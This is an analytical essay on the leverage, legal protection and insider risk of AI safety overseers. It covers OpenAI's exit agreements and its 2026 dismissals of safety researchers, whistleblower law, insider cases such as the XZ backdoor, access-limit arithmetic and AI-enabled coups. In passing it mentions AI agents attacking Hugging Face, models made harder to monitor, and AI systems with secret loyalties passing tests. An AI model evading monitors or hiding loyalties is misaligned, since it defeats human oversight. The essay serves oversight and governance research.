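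*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a narrower measure, the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help. In October, they completed about 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

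Researchers whose work AI agents can do will lose leverage, because their employer can finish the next release without them. But when an agent succeeds at only 46% of its tasks, someone has to identify which ones it got right. As agents produce more work, the company loses more if it has no one who can do this.

Suppose 20 researchers produce 5 each, or 100 in total, so that losing any one of them costs 5. Agents then raise the total to 300, but four of the researchers have to direct and check everything. If each is the only person who understands a quarter of the work, one departure puts 75 at risk, 15 times as much as before. The other 16 have almost no leverage. If instead any of the four could take over from another, the company would be in the strong position of an employer with several backups. So automation can shrink the leverage of the staff as a whole and concentrate it in a few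 people, unless the company trains them to cover for one another. (AI systems may take over some of the checking as well, which would move the dependence again.)

The same change would make mass threats to quit less effective. In 2023 OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff. A future board might be able to keep much of the research going with a small group of loyal specialists, so a letter signed by 700 employees would carry less weight, and the board would depend more on the specialists' consent. This could protect a board that dismissed a popular chief executive for good reason, but it would also help a chief executive ignore staff objections.

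Staff who expect AI to replace them may bargain differently before it can do their jobs. OpenAI's leaders have written that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, according to Gizmodo. At one release every 110 days, that leaves about four more releases from December 2026. In the earlier example, a safety lead did better to keep her word with four releases ahead of her, but to threaten to leave with three. If she expected a model to take her job in 2028, the prospect of future work would stop restraining her early in 2027.

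## The employer's power over its overseers

An employer can commit hold-up too. In the earlier example, once the company had a trained deputy, it had a reason to cut the safety lead's pay from the agreed 8 to 6. She would have found it hard to leave, because by then she had made specific investments of her own. An overseer may spend a year learning test systems that no other company uses, and may move to another country for the job. Much of her best work is confidential, so she can't show it to the next employer. She also receives much of her pay in shares that become hers only if she stays.

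A company in this position is more likely to want an overseer's silence than a cut in her pay. It could ask her to drop an objection, soften a report or approve a release before the tests finish. An earlier release may be worth far more to the company than any saving on her salary.

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An overseer who loses her access can't look up the logs that would support her. If the company says publicly that she mishandled secrets, other AI companies may hesitate to hire her, since nearly every oversight job involves secrets. A foreign specialist on an H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

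If nobody can write down an overseer's duties in advance, that also favours the employer. Rules on confidential information can't cover every conversation with an outside evaluator, just as a contract can't cover every test. The employer normally decides afterwards how to interpret the rules where they have gaps, which gives it power over the overseer.

### How unvested shares raise the cost of objecting

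Suppose a company gives a tester shares worth $4 million, which vest (become hers) in equal parts over four years. After one year, $3 million is still unvested. A rival offers her the same salary and $2 million of its own shares over the next three years. If her employer dismissed her, the rival would be warier and offer only $1 million. She wants to tell the board she objects to a release, and thinks doing so would raise her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points.

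The table shows what each choice would cost her, in millions of dollars, at the original share price and after the employer's shares have tripled. The rival's offers stay the same.

| | Original price | After tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | 3 | 9 |
| Cost of resigning to join the rival | 1 | 7 |
| Cost of dismissal | 2 | 8 |
| Expected cost of objecting | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The company's success has quadrupled what the overseer would lose by making the same objection, even though nobody has threatened her. Deferred pay can discourage hold-up by employees, but someone who resigns for a good reason loses just as much as someone who resigns opportunistically.

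The pressure falls as the shares vest, unless the company keeps adding new grants. It is also weaker for people who are already rich. Someone who has sold $20 million of shares may hardly notice an expected loss of $800,000, so recent recruits probably feel the pressure most. A private company can keep some control even after shares vest, because staff may be able to sell them only when the company arranges a sale.

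A company could reduce the cost of honest dissent by letting shares vest for another year after a dismissal, unless an independent arbitrator confirmed serious misconduct. The overseer in the example would then keep $3 million of her $9 million. Dismissal would cost her $5 million instead of $8 million, and the expected cost of objecting would fall from $0.8 million to $0.5 million.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

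Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, which was pay they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. In May the news site Vox revealed the terms. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity, some of them signed by Altman. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

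This is close to a textbook case of hold-up by an employer. The staff had done the work, and the company then let them keep the pay only if they made a new promise. OpenAI could have answered that the equity documents employees accepted when they joined allowed this demand, but few of them had noticed the clause, so it can't have had much influence on their decision to take the job.

The threat could work without OpenAI carrying it out. People who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no concerns or wasn't free to voice them. Press coverage forced OpenAI to retreat, while the law offered "scant protection", according to Sayidali and colleagues. When David Robinson later resigned, he could criticise OpenAI openly. However, the practice didn't disappear from the industry, as Sofia Liguori's lifelong clause at Google DeepMind showed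 in 2026.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they worried about weren't illegal. They wanted companies to create an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other channels had failed.

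### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI has dismissed several safety staff in disputed circumstances. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Officially, Aschenbrenner's main offence was sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. He says the company told him that he would have received only a warning if he hadn't also written a memo about security, as *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) recounts. In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

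The dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at the start of October 2026 drew far more attention. Korbak had studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. He was also the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on that investigation too, and on an agreement among companies to keep their models monitorable. Wang helped lead the programme that produces safety cases, written arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

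OpenAI initially said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

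The researchers published their account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the information behind a September article about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra models harder to monitor. They write that the article harmed their work, because they were trying to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They also deny exceeding their job mandates in their contacts with other organisations.

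Each of them heard a different reason. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

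Balesni says that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies this. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed, and discussed the work with directors and top executives.

Wang's case involved an executive's email inbox, which OpenAI had given her access to for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, the executive's messages appeared among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes.

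The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests. OpenAI refers to its policies, while the researchers mostly appeal to the "norms" of the time. Someone can follow everyday practice and still break a written rule. If that happened here, it matters a great deal whether OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct from other people. OpenAI also didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, although Korbak says METR was the only reason he heard. Both accounts could be true if the manager who dismissed Korbak left something out.

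On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain itself by 13 November. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that the company had checked the three researchers' personal phones. It reportedly found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR. The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence for either side, because many people use them for ordinary privacy, and the setting destroys the record that might have shown a leak or ruled one out.

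At that point, the lawmakers were still asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If so, sharing it could have been dangerous. METR declined to comment. The researchers also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

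OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold the evidence, such as confidentiality and the risk of a lawsuit. It could still show the evidence to an independent lawyer and publish the lawyer's conclusion, as it did after the board dismissed Altman. It could also publish the policies, which would show whether they were as clear as the company claims.

### What the two accounts imply for oversight

If OpenAI is right, overseers can do their jobs as long as they follow the rules, and the dismissals may even have helped oversight, because a company will admit outside evaluators to its most sensitive systems only if it trusts its staff to control what leaves the company. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including bringing evaluators inside the company and preserving its ability to monitor models.

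If the researchers are right, one of the most important jobs in oversight has become very risky. The contact for an investigation has to make quick judgements about what to reveal, and the company could later treat any of them as misconduct. The next person in Korbak's position would be wise to clear every message with a lawyer. Nolan reports that METR and Redwood had only six days of access at OpenAI, so a two-day wait for clearance would have used up a third of it.

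Colleagues do not know which account is true, but a tester who thinks there is even a one-in-four chance that the researchers are right has a reason to say less to outsiders. The researchers say that former colleagues are already afraid to speak, but the researchers are not neutral, and it is difficult to count people who have stopped speaking.

The dismissals are also evidence of how much leverage the two employees had. OpenAI let them go even though they had worked on the investigation of its most serious known incident, so it either thought it could manage without them or thought keeping them was riskier than losing them. By October, Korbak had probably lost any bargaining power that came from being METR's contact, because METR had published its report in late August.

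Protecting overseers from dismissal wouldn't be enough if executives ignored their warnings. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since paused training and testing of its most capable models.

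### Whom the law protects, and for telling whom

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for this situation. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table compares it with the state's general whistleblower law, the leading federal bill and the EU's rules.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
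|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected breaches of the law | Government bodies, or people in the company with power over the employee or the problem | Damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
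| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill, as introduced in 2025) | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Federal officials, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Compensation and interim relief, with details set by each country |

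SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only people whose job is to deal with the most serious risks. A researcher who happens to discover a danger while building a model has to rely on the general law, which helps only if the danger involves something illegal. SB 53 doesn't cover contractors or outside evaluators either. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

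What an overseer reports also matters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Weak monitoring of one test might not qualify. But the law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an overseer can report a failure to follow the framework without showing that a catastrophe is likely.

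Such reports could be valuable because investigators struggle to get information from companies. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. These are one side's claims, but a tester who knew what had happened could give the attorney general what the company had left out.

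None of this would clearly have protected Korbak or Balesni for sharing information with METR. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, as saying that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. SB 53 could have applied if either man had sent the same information to the attorney general and reasonably believed that it revealed a serious danger or a breach. Wang's case, as she describes it, didn't involve a disclosure.

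Retaliation is hard to prove even when the report is protected. Sayidali and colleagues use Beiermeister's dismissal as an example, since the company gave an unrelated reason that outsiders can't check. SB 53 partly solves this problem. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can also temporarily halt the retaliation, which matters because a lawsuit can last longer than the shares take to vest.

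Federal protection is still only a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would extend protection to contractors and to reports of dangers that break no law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to broaden the proposals before it. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. If that override covered SB 53's whistleblower rules, overseers would lose those protections unless Congress replaced them.

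The EU's rules cover the widest range of people. The AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act from 2 August 2026, and the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. A private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so it probably falls outside the directive too. A tester in San Francisco can write to the AI Office about a model on sale in Europe, but European law may not stop a Californian employer from firing her for it.

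### Could protection shield the misuse of secrets?

Bullock thinks disclosures to private groups probably shouldn't have legal protection, and there is a good case for that view. A private group may not keep secrets as well as a government office, and a description of a gap in monitoring could help an attacker. Stronger protection could also let an employee who expected to be fired for leaking file a safety report first and then call the dismissal retaliation. A company that had some evidence of the leak, but not clear and convincing evidence, might then have to keep someone it distrusted close to its model weights.

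This objection is strongest against protecting disclosures to anyone, and much weaker against laws like SB 53, which protect a particular report to a particular recipient. Someone who sends one file to the attorney general and another to a rival is protected only for the first. Since 2016, American trade-secret law has similarly given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

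Evaluators whom the company has invited are a harder case, because it already trusts them with some of its secrets. The company could name its contacts in writing, list what they may share, and promise a same-day answer about anything else. Lawmakers could then protect any message that stayed within the list. OpenAI and Korbak could have settled much of their disagreement by checking his messages against such a list, if the messages still existed.

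A list wouldn't help an overseer who found something the company didn't want the evaluator to see. She would have to take it to the attorney general, and her warning would be of little use unless someone there could understand it.

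## Insider risk among people with privileged access

An overseer could cause harm with the same access that lets her find dangers, so an employer has some reason for caution even with good staff. Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, deliberately or not. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe an insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They classify insiders by traits such as whether they mean to do wrong, whether an outsider directs them, and whether they turned before or after joining.

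Hold-up is only a small part of insider risk. A tester who wants a raise has to ask the company for it, but insiders can also act in secret, for example by copying a model's weights for a foreign government.

### Malice, recruitment, coercion and error

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Nuclear operators rarely tell one another about security failures, so Bunn and Sagan also used cases from armies, banks and intelligence agencies. They chose the cases for their lessons, so the cases are better evidence of how protection fails than of how often it fails.

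Some insiders act on a grievance. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 92% of cases followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

Other insiders work for a foreign state. Martin and Mercer think insiders recruited and directed by a capable state can do the most harm. They add that most known insiders turned after they were hired, so screening applicants would not have caught them. AI companies have had at least one serious case. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) mentions a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

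Coercion can turn even a loyal employee into an insider threat. In 2004 thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. As Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can stop people from protecting their families. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, and a court acquitted him, which shows how hard it can be to tell a victim from an accomplice.

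Finally, people make mistakes. John Deutch handled highly classified files on an insecure computer connected to the internet while he was director of the CIA. One security expert whom Bunn and Sagan quote thinks careless staff are a bigger threat overall than malicious ones, and estimates that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are useless or harmful. Removing those rules might prevent more mistakes than extra training, because staff usually ignore rules they think are senseless.

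### A threat, a leak and a blackmailed tester

Suppose an employee who monitors a model says she will stop work unless she gets a raise. This is ordinary hold-up, and the remedy is a trained deputy. If she instead threatens to disable the monitoring system, a deputy is much less useful, because she could do the damage whoever was on duty. The company would have to remove her access first. Her threat is closer to blackmail, and it is an insider risk even if she never carries it out.

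An insider might also disable the system for an hour without making any demands, to prove that nobody would notice. Bunn and Sagan describe a similar case at the Ignalina nuclear power plant, where Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus in the control system to draw attention to weak security and earn a reward. A more extreme case is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The best available evidence suggests that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines, sent them to revive interest in the threat and probably didn't intend to kill anyone. People who study a danger that others ignore may be tempted to demonstrate it. An AI company can reduce that temptation by giving its testers a permitted way to attack its safeguards and by acting on what they find.

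Leaking to a regulator is harder to classify. Martin and Mercer include leaking among the things insiders do, and reputation among the valuable things an organisation entrusts to its staff. By that standard, an overseer who tells the attorney general about a hidden danger looks like an insider. But the definition doesn't settle whose harm counts, and her report may hurt the company while protecting everyone else. Laws such as SB 53 offer a more practical test, which depends on what she reports and to whom. A security team that treats every contact with a regulator as a warning sign would be helping the employer to silence its overseers. (OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 disagree about whether their contacts with outsiders crossed the line.)

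A blackmailer could force a tester to approve a model she would otherwise reject, or to keep quiet about a flaw. This fits the last premise of the hold-up argument, that others might exploit an overseer's position through her. More pay wouldn't protect her, since she isn't doing it for money. She needs someone she can tell without losing her job. If the company dismisses everyone who admits to being compromised, the blackmailer can also use the threat of dismissal against her.

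### Vetting, continuing care and exit

Personnel security aims to reduce insider risk among staff. Martin and Mercer divide it into measures taken before an organisation trusts someone, those taken afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Before hiring, the organisation confirms the applicant's identity, criminal record and work history, and may look for large debts or links to hostile groups. Afterwards, it looks for unusual behaviour, lets colleagues report concerns in confidence, and supports people who are in trouble.

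Many of these practices have little evidence behind them. Traits such as narcissism are associated with only a slightly higher risk, and researchers have not found reliable signs that someone is about to turn against their organisation. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on 35 years of research, much of it from an American defence centre. It favours studying people over relying purely on technology, but acknowledges large gaps.

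Vetting has missed some of the worst offenders. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had been a trusted employee of a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

Continuing review can fail even when the warning signs are obvious. Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Bunn and Sagan explain that removing him would have taken a lot of paperwork, and that he was about to move to another base anyway. The army also wanted to keep someone with his specialty. An AI company with only one person who can run an important test would have the same reason to overlook worrying behaviour, so scarcity can increase insider risk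 as well as bargaining power.

Dismissing everyone who worries their managers would be a mistake. In the study of computer sabotage, 97% of the saboteurs had attracted concern from supervisors or colleagues, but many harmless people also attract concern. If one employee in 1,000 is a future saboteur, and 97% of saboteurs and 5% of everyone else behave in worrying ways, then only about one worrying employee in 50 is a saboteur. Dismissing all 50 would also give each of them a grievance. Bunn and Sagan recommend less drastic measures, such as setting up a complaints process that leads to action, praising good work, and dealing with bullying bosses.

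Someone who helps run the security system is especially hard to catch. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation. He also avoided jobs that required a lie detector test. Bunn and Sagan therefore want the strictest review for the people who know most about an organisation's defences against insiders. At an AI company, these people would include the staff who design its monitoring, and perhaps few of their colleagues know enough to review them.

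The last stage is exit. According to Martin and Mercer, people often keep access they no longer need when they change roles. The same can happen when they leave, and they may also take information with them. Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, took classified files home because, by his own account, they would make later consulting work easier. An employer should cancel access on time, recover files and devices, and explain which duties of secrecy continue. But it also needs the departing overseer to answer her successor's questions, which she is unlikely to do if she was escorted out of the building.

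### The pressure on the maintainer of XZ

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. For years its main maintainer was Lasse Collin, who worked on it unpaid. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows how an attacker took advantage of this.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small, useful fixes. In April 2022 a stranger called Jigar Kumar started complaining on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow. In June Kumar wrote, "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Another stranger, Dennis Ens, said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. By the end of June, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer".

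The complaints probably came from the attacker's side, since several of the email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. By December 2022 Tan could change the official code directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), no longer needed anyone's approval. In February 2024, Tan added a backdoor, a hidden way into computers running the software. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it about five weeks later. The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux, but LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported that it had apparently been caught before anyone could exploit it. Nobody has publicly identified Tan. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) argues that the operation's sophistication suggests a state was behind it.

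The pressure worked partly because the complaints were reasonable. XZ did depend too much on one tired man, and anyone worried about that would have told him to find a second maintainer, the role Tan took. Tan had also done more than two years of good work before adding the backdoor, and vetting relies on that sort of evidence.

An AI company is in a better position than Collin was, because it can check identities and pay for help. Still, a tester who is three weeks behind on a release may give passwords to a helpful contractor without much vetting. A company that trains a deputy before the tester is desperate has time to choose the right person and can keep reviewing the deputy's work.

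### Access limits, clearances and reports to regulators

The main proposal for AI companies is to give fewer people access to the most valuable systems. Gekker and colleagues report that RAND, an American research organisation, made this a priority in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Within minutes, a single insider could copy a file that represents years of research.

Gekker and colleagues also propose adapting government security clearances for sensitive jobs at AI companies. Ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past employment, while clearance investigators also look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. The government could grant full clearances to some AI researchers or run selected checks without issuing a clearance. Either way, the company would repeat the checks periodically.

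This proposal ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness in an exercise that drew on more than 20 experts. Several co-authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies, and they disclose that some of the paper's recommendations could bring the company business. That conflict matters more for their advice on testing and audits than for their advice on clearances.

The larger problem is that clearances would reduce the supply of overseers. American clearances normally require citizenship, and investigations can take months. If half of the people who could run a test were ineligible, the other half would gain bargaining power and the company would find it harder to train deputies. Clearances would also give the government power over overseers. A tester who could lose her career along with her clearance might hesitate to criticise how an agency used a model. An overworked tester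 might avoid therapy if she expected to have to explain it to an investigator. Gekker and colleagues accept part of this criticism, warning that overly strict personnel security can "create single points of failure" and put off talented people.

Companies could also report to regulators on insider risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to do this under the laws of California and New York and the EU's Code. A company would consider an insider's means, motive and opportunity separately. Means include how much more harm someone could do with an internal model than with a public one. For motive, the company would describe its vetting and say how many people it had flagged. For opportunity, it would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, including those who can use versions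 with reduced safety filters. It would also say whether staff could confidentially report attempts to coerce them.

These reports would go to the regulator in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use the details. Delaney and colleagues want a report at least every three months, and within 14 days if a change undermines the company's case that its internal use is safe. Their recommendations go beyond what the laws require. The reports may reveal weaknesses, since Anthropic admitted in a February 2026 risk report that its existing protections could not stop sophisticated insiders.

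A count of people with access helps regulators judge the risk of theft, but it could encourage them to think the smallest number is always best. They would also need to know, as with the bus factor, how many of those people can do each urgent task alone.

### How many people should have access?

Limiting access reduces the number of potential traitors, but it makes each remaining person harder to replace and more worth corrupting. If n people have access to a model's weights, and each has an independent chance b of stealing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ. If any one of them can do an urgent task, and each has an independent chance a of being absent when it comes up, the chance that nobody is available is aⁿ.

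The table uses invented figures of 1% for betrayal and 10% for absence. It assumes that a theft would cost the company $1 billion, that three urgent tasks arise each year, and that each costs $100 million if nobody is there to do it.

| People with access | Chance of a theft in a year | Chance nobody is available for a task | Expected yearly cost, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 40 |
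| 2 | 2% | 1% | 23 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.1% | 30 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% | 49 |
| 50 | 39.5% | Almost none | 395 |

Cutting access from 50 people to five prevents most of the expected thefts and hardly affects the work. Going from two people to one barely reduces the risk of theft but makes an absence ten times as damaging. The best number depends on the stakes. If a theft would cost $5 billion, a single person would be cheapest. But this calculation leaves out bargaining power, which is another reason to have a second person.

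The simple calculation also assumes that each person's chance of betrayal stays the same as the group shrinks. A foreign intelligence service with five targets instead of 50 can spend more effort on each. If this doubled each person's chance of betrayal to 2%, the chance of a theft would be 9.6% with five people, still far below the original 39.5% with 50. So following RAND's advice would still reduce the risk when a company starts with many people, though by less than the simple calculation suggests.

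The conflict largely disappears when the betrayal is keeping quiet. One thief is enough to steal the weights, but someone who wants to hide a dangerous flaw has to silence everyone who would report it. If one tester has a 1% chance of hiding the flaw, two who see the same results and can each report them have a 0.01% chance of both hiding it, assuming they act independently. Corrupting a sole tester is therefore much more useful than corrupting one of several.

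Companies can limit insider risk by giving people different kinds of access. Many testers only need to send a model questions and read its answers, which they can do without being able to copy the weights. A company could give two people access to the weights and let six others run tests. It would then have several replacements for most testing work without giving all eight the chance to steal the weights. This works less well for tests that require changing the model itself.

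The weakest assumption is that each person's failure or absence is independent of the others'. The two Northern Bank managers came under pressure on the same night, and two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders. Yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey they describe considered such a conspiracy highly credible. Absences can also coincide, as when colleagues resign together. If there is a 2% chance that one event removes everyone, the chance of having nobody for the task is about 3% with two people and 2.1% with three, and adding more staff cannot bring it below 2%.

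### Could a few insiders seize power?

The most alarming insider risk is that a few people could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going. If AI systems could fill these roles, a leader would no longer need those people's consent.

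Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. Leaders could openly replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties, which might pass tests and spread to later models or to the military. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and attack computer networks. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in such areas. A coup might not need control of a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

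Davidson and colleagues worry most about heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, rather than ordinary testers. An overseer's bargaining power can be a safeguard against such leaders. If a chief executive needs 20 specialists to build and check a model, any of them could warn someone outside or refuse to help with a coup. That safeguard disappears if AI systems do the work and answer only to the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues also point out that leaders could demand exclusive access on security grounds. Access limits that protect a company from theft could therefore remove a check on the people who run it.

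In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson answered the common objection that this is science fiction by arguing that military coups have been frequent where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception through most of history. He also argued that a country would depend less on healthy, empowered citizens to stay competitive once AI did their work. History is good evidence that some people would want to seize power this way, but it can't show that AI would give them the means. Rival companies and governments with similar systems might expose or resist an attempt. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, since they think the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead of the others or if armies deploy fully autonomous weapons.

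One reader of the LessWrong summary was as worried about outside hackers as about leaders, because a hacker who impersonated a trusted insider could gain the same control, however small and honest the trusted group was. This is an argument for better computer security as well as checks on staff.

Another reader questioned whether preventing human coups should be a priority at all. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. A human coup could then be the lesser evil if it ended the race to build AI and so lowered the chance of an AI takeover by more than 10 percentage points. One reply was that a coup might make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with few people to check them. A coup in one country also might not end an international race. Several measures, such as testing models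 for hidden goals, would reduce both risks, so any trade-off has to be judged one measure at a time.

The most important objection for oversight is that leaders could use the fear of a coup to install their allies as supervisors of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, although some, such as government oversight of a company, would be beyond one executive's control. Requiring several people to approve an action would offer little protection if the same leader had chosen them all.

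## Redundancy: backups, shared approval and their limits

Backups and joint approval affect safety as well as bargaining. Backups keep work going when someone is missing, but they increase the risk that one person lets something dangerous through. Joint approval reduces that risk by giving each overseer a veto, but it makes absences more disruptive.

### What a second person adds

Two overseers who can cover for each other, as in the example about access to model weights, are both absent 1% of the time if each is absent 10% of the time for unrelated reasons. That is about four days a year, compared with 37 for a single overseer. If the work needs both of them, it stalls whenever either is absent, which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of the time, or 69 days a year.

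Wrongful approvals follow the same arithmetic in reverse. Suppose each of two overseers would wrongly approve a dangerous model 10% of the time, independently of the other. The model gets through 19% of the time if one signature is enough, because the company can go to the second overseer after the first refuses, and 1% of the time if both have to sign.

| Whose consent or work the company needs | Chance the work stalls | Chance a dangerous model gets approval |
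|---|---|---|
| The only overseer | 10% | 10% |
| Either of two | 1% | 19% |
| Both of two | 19% | 1% |
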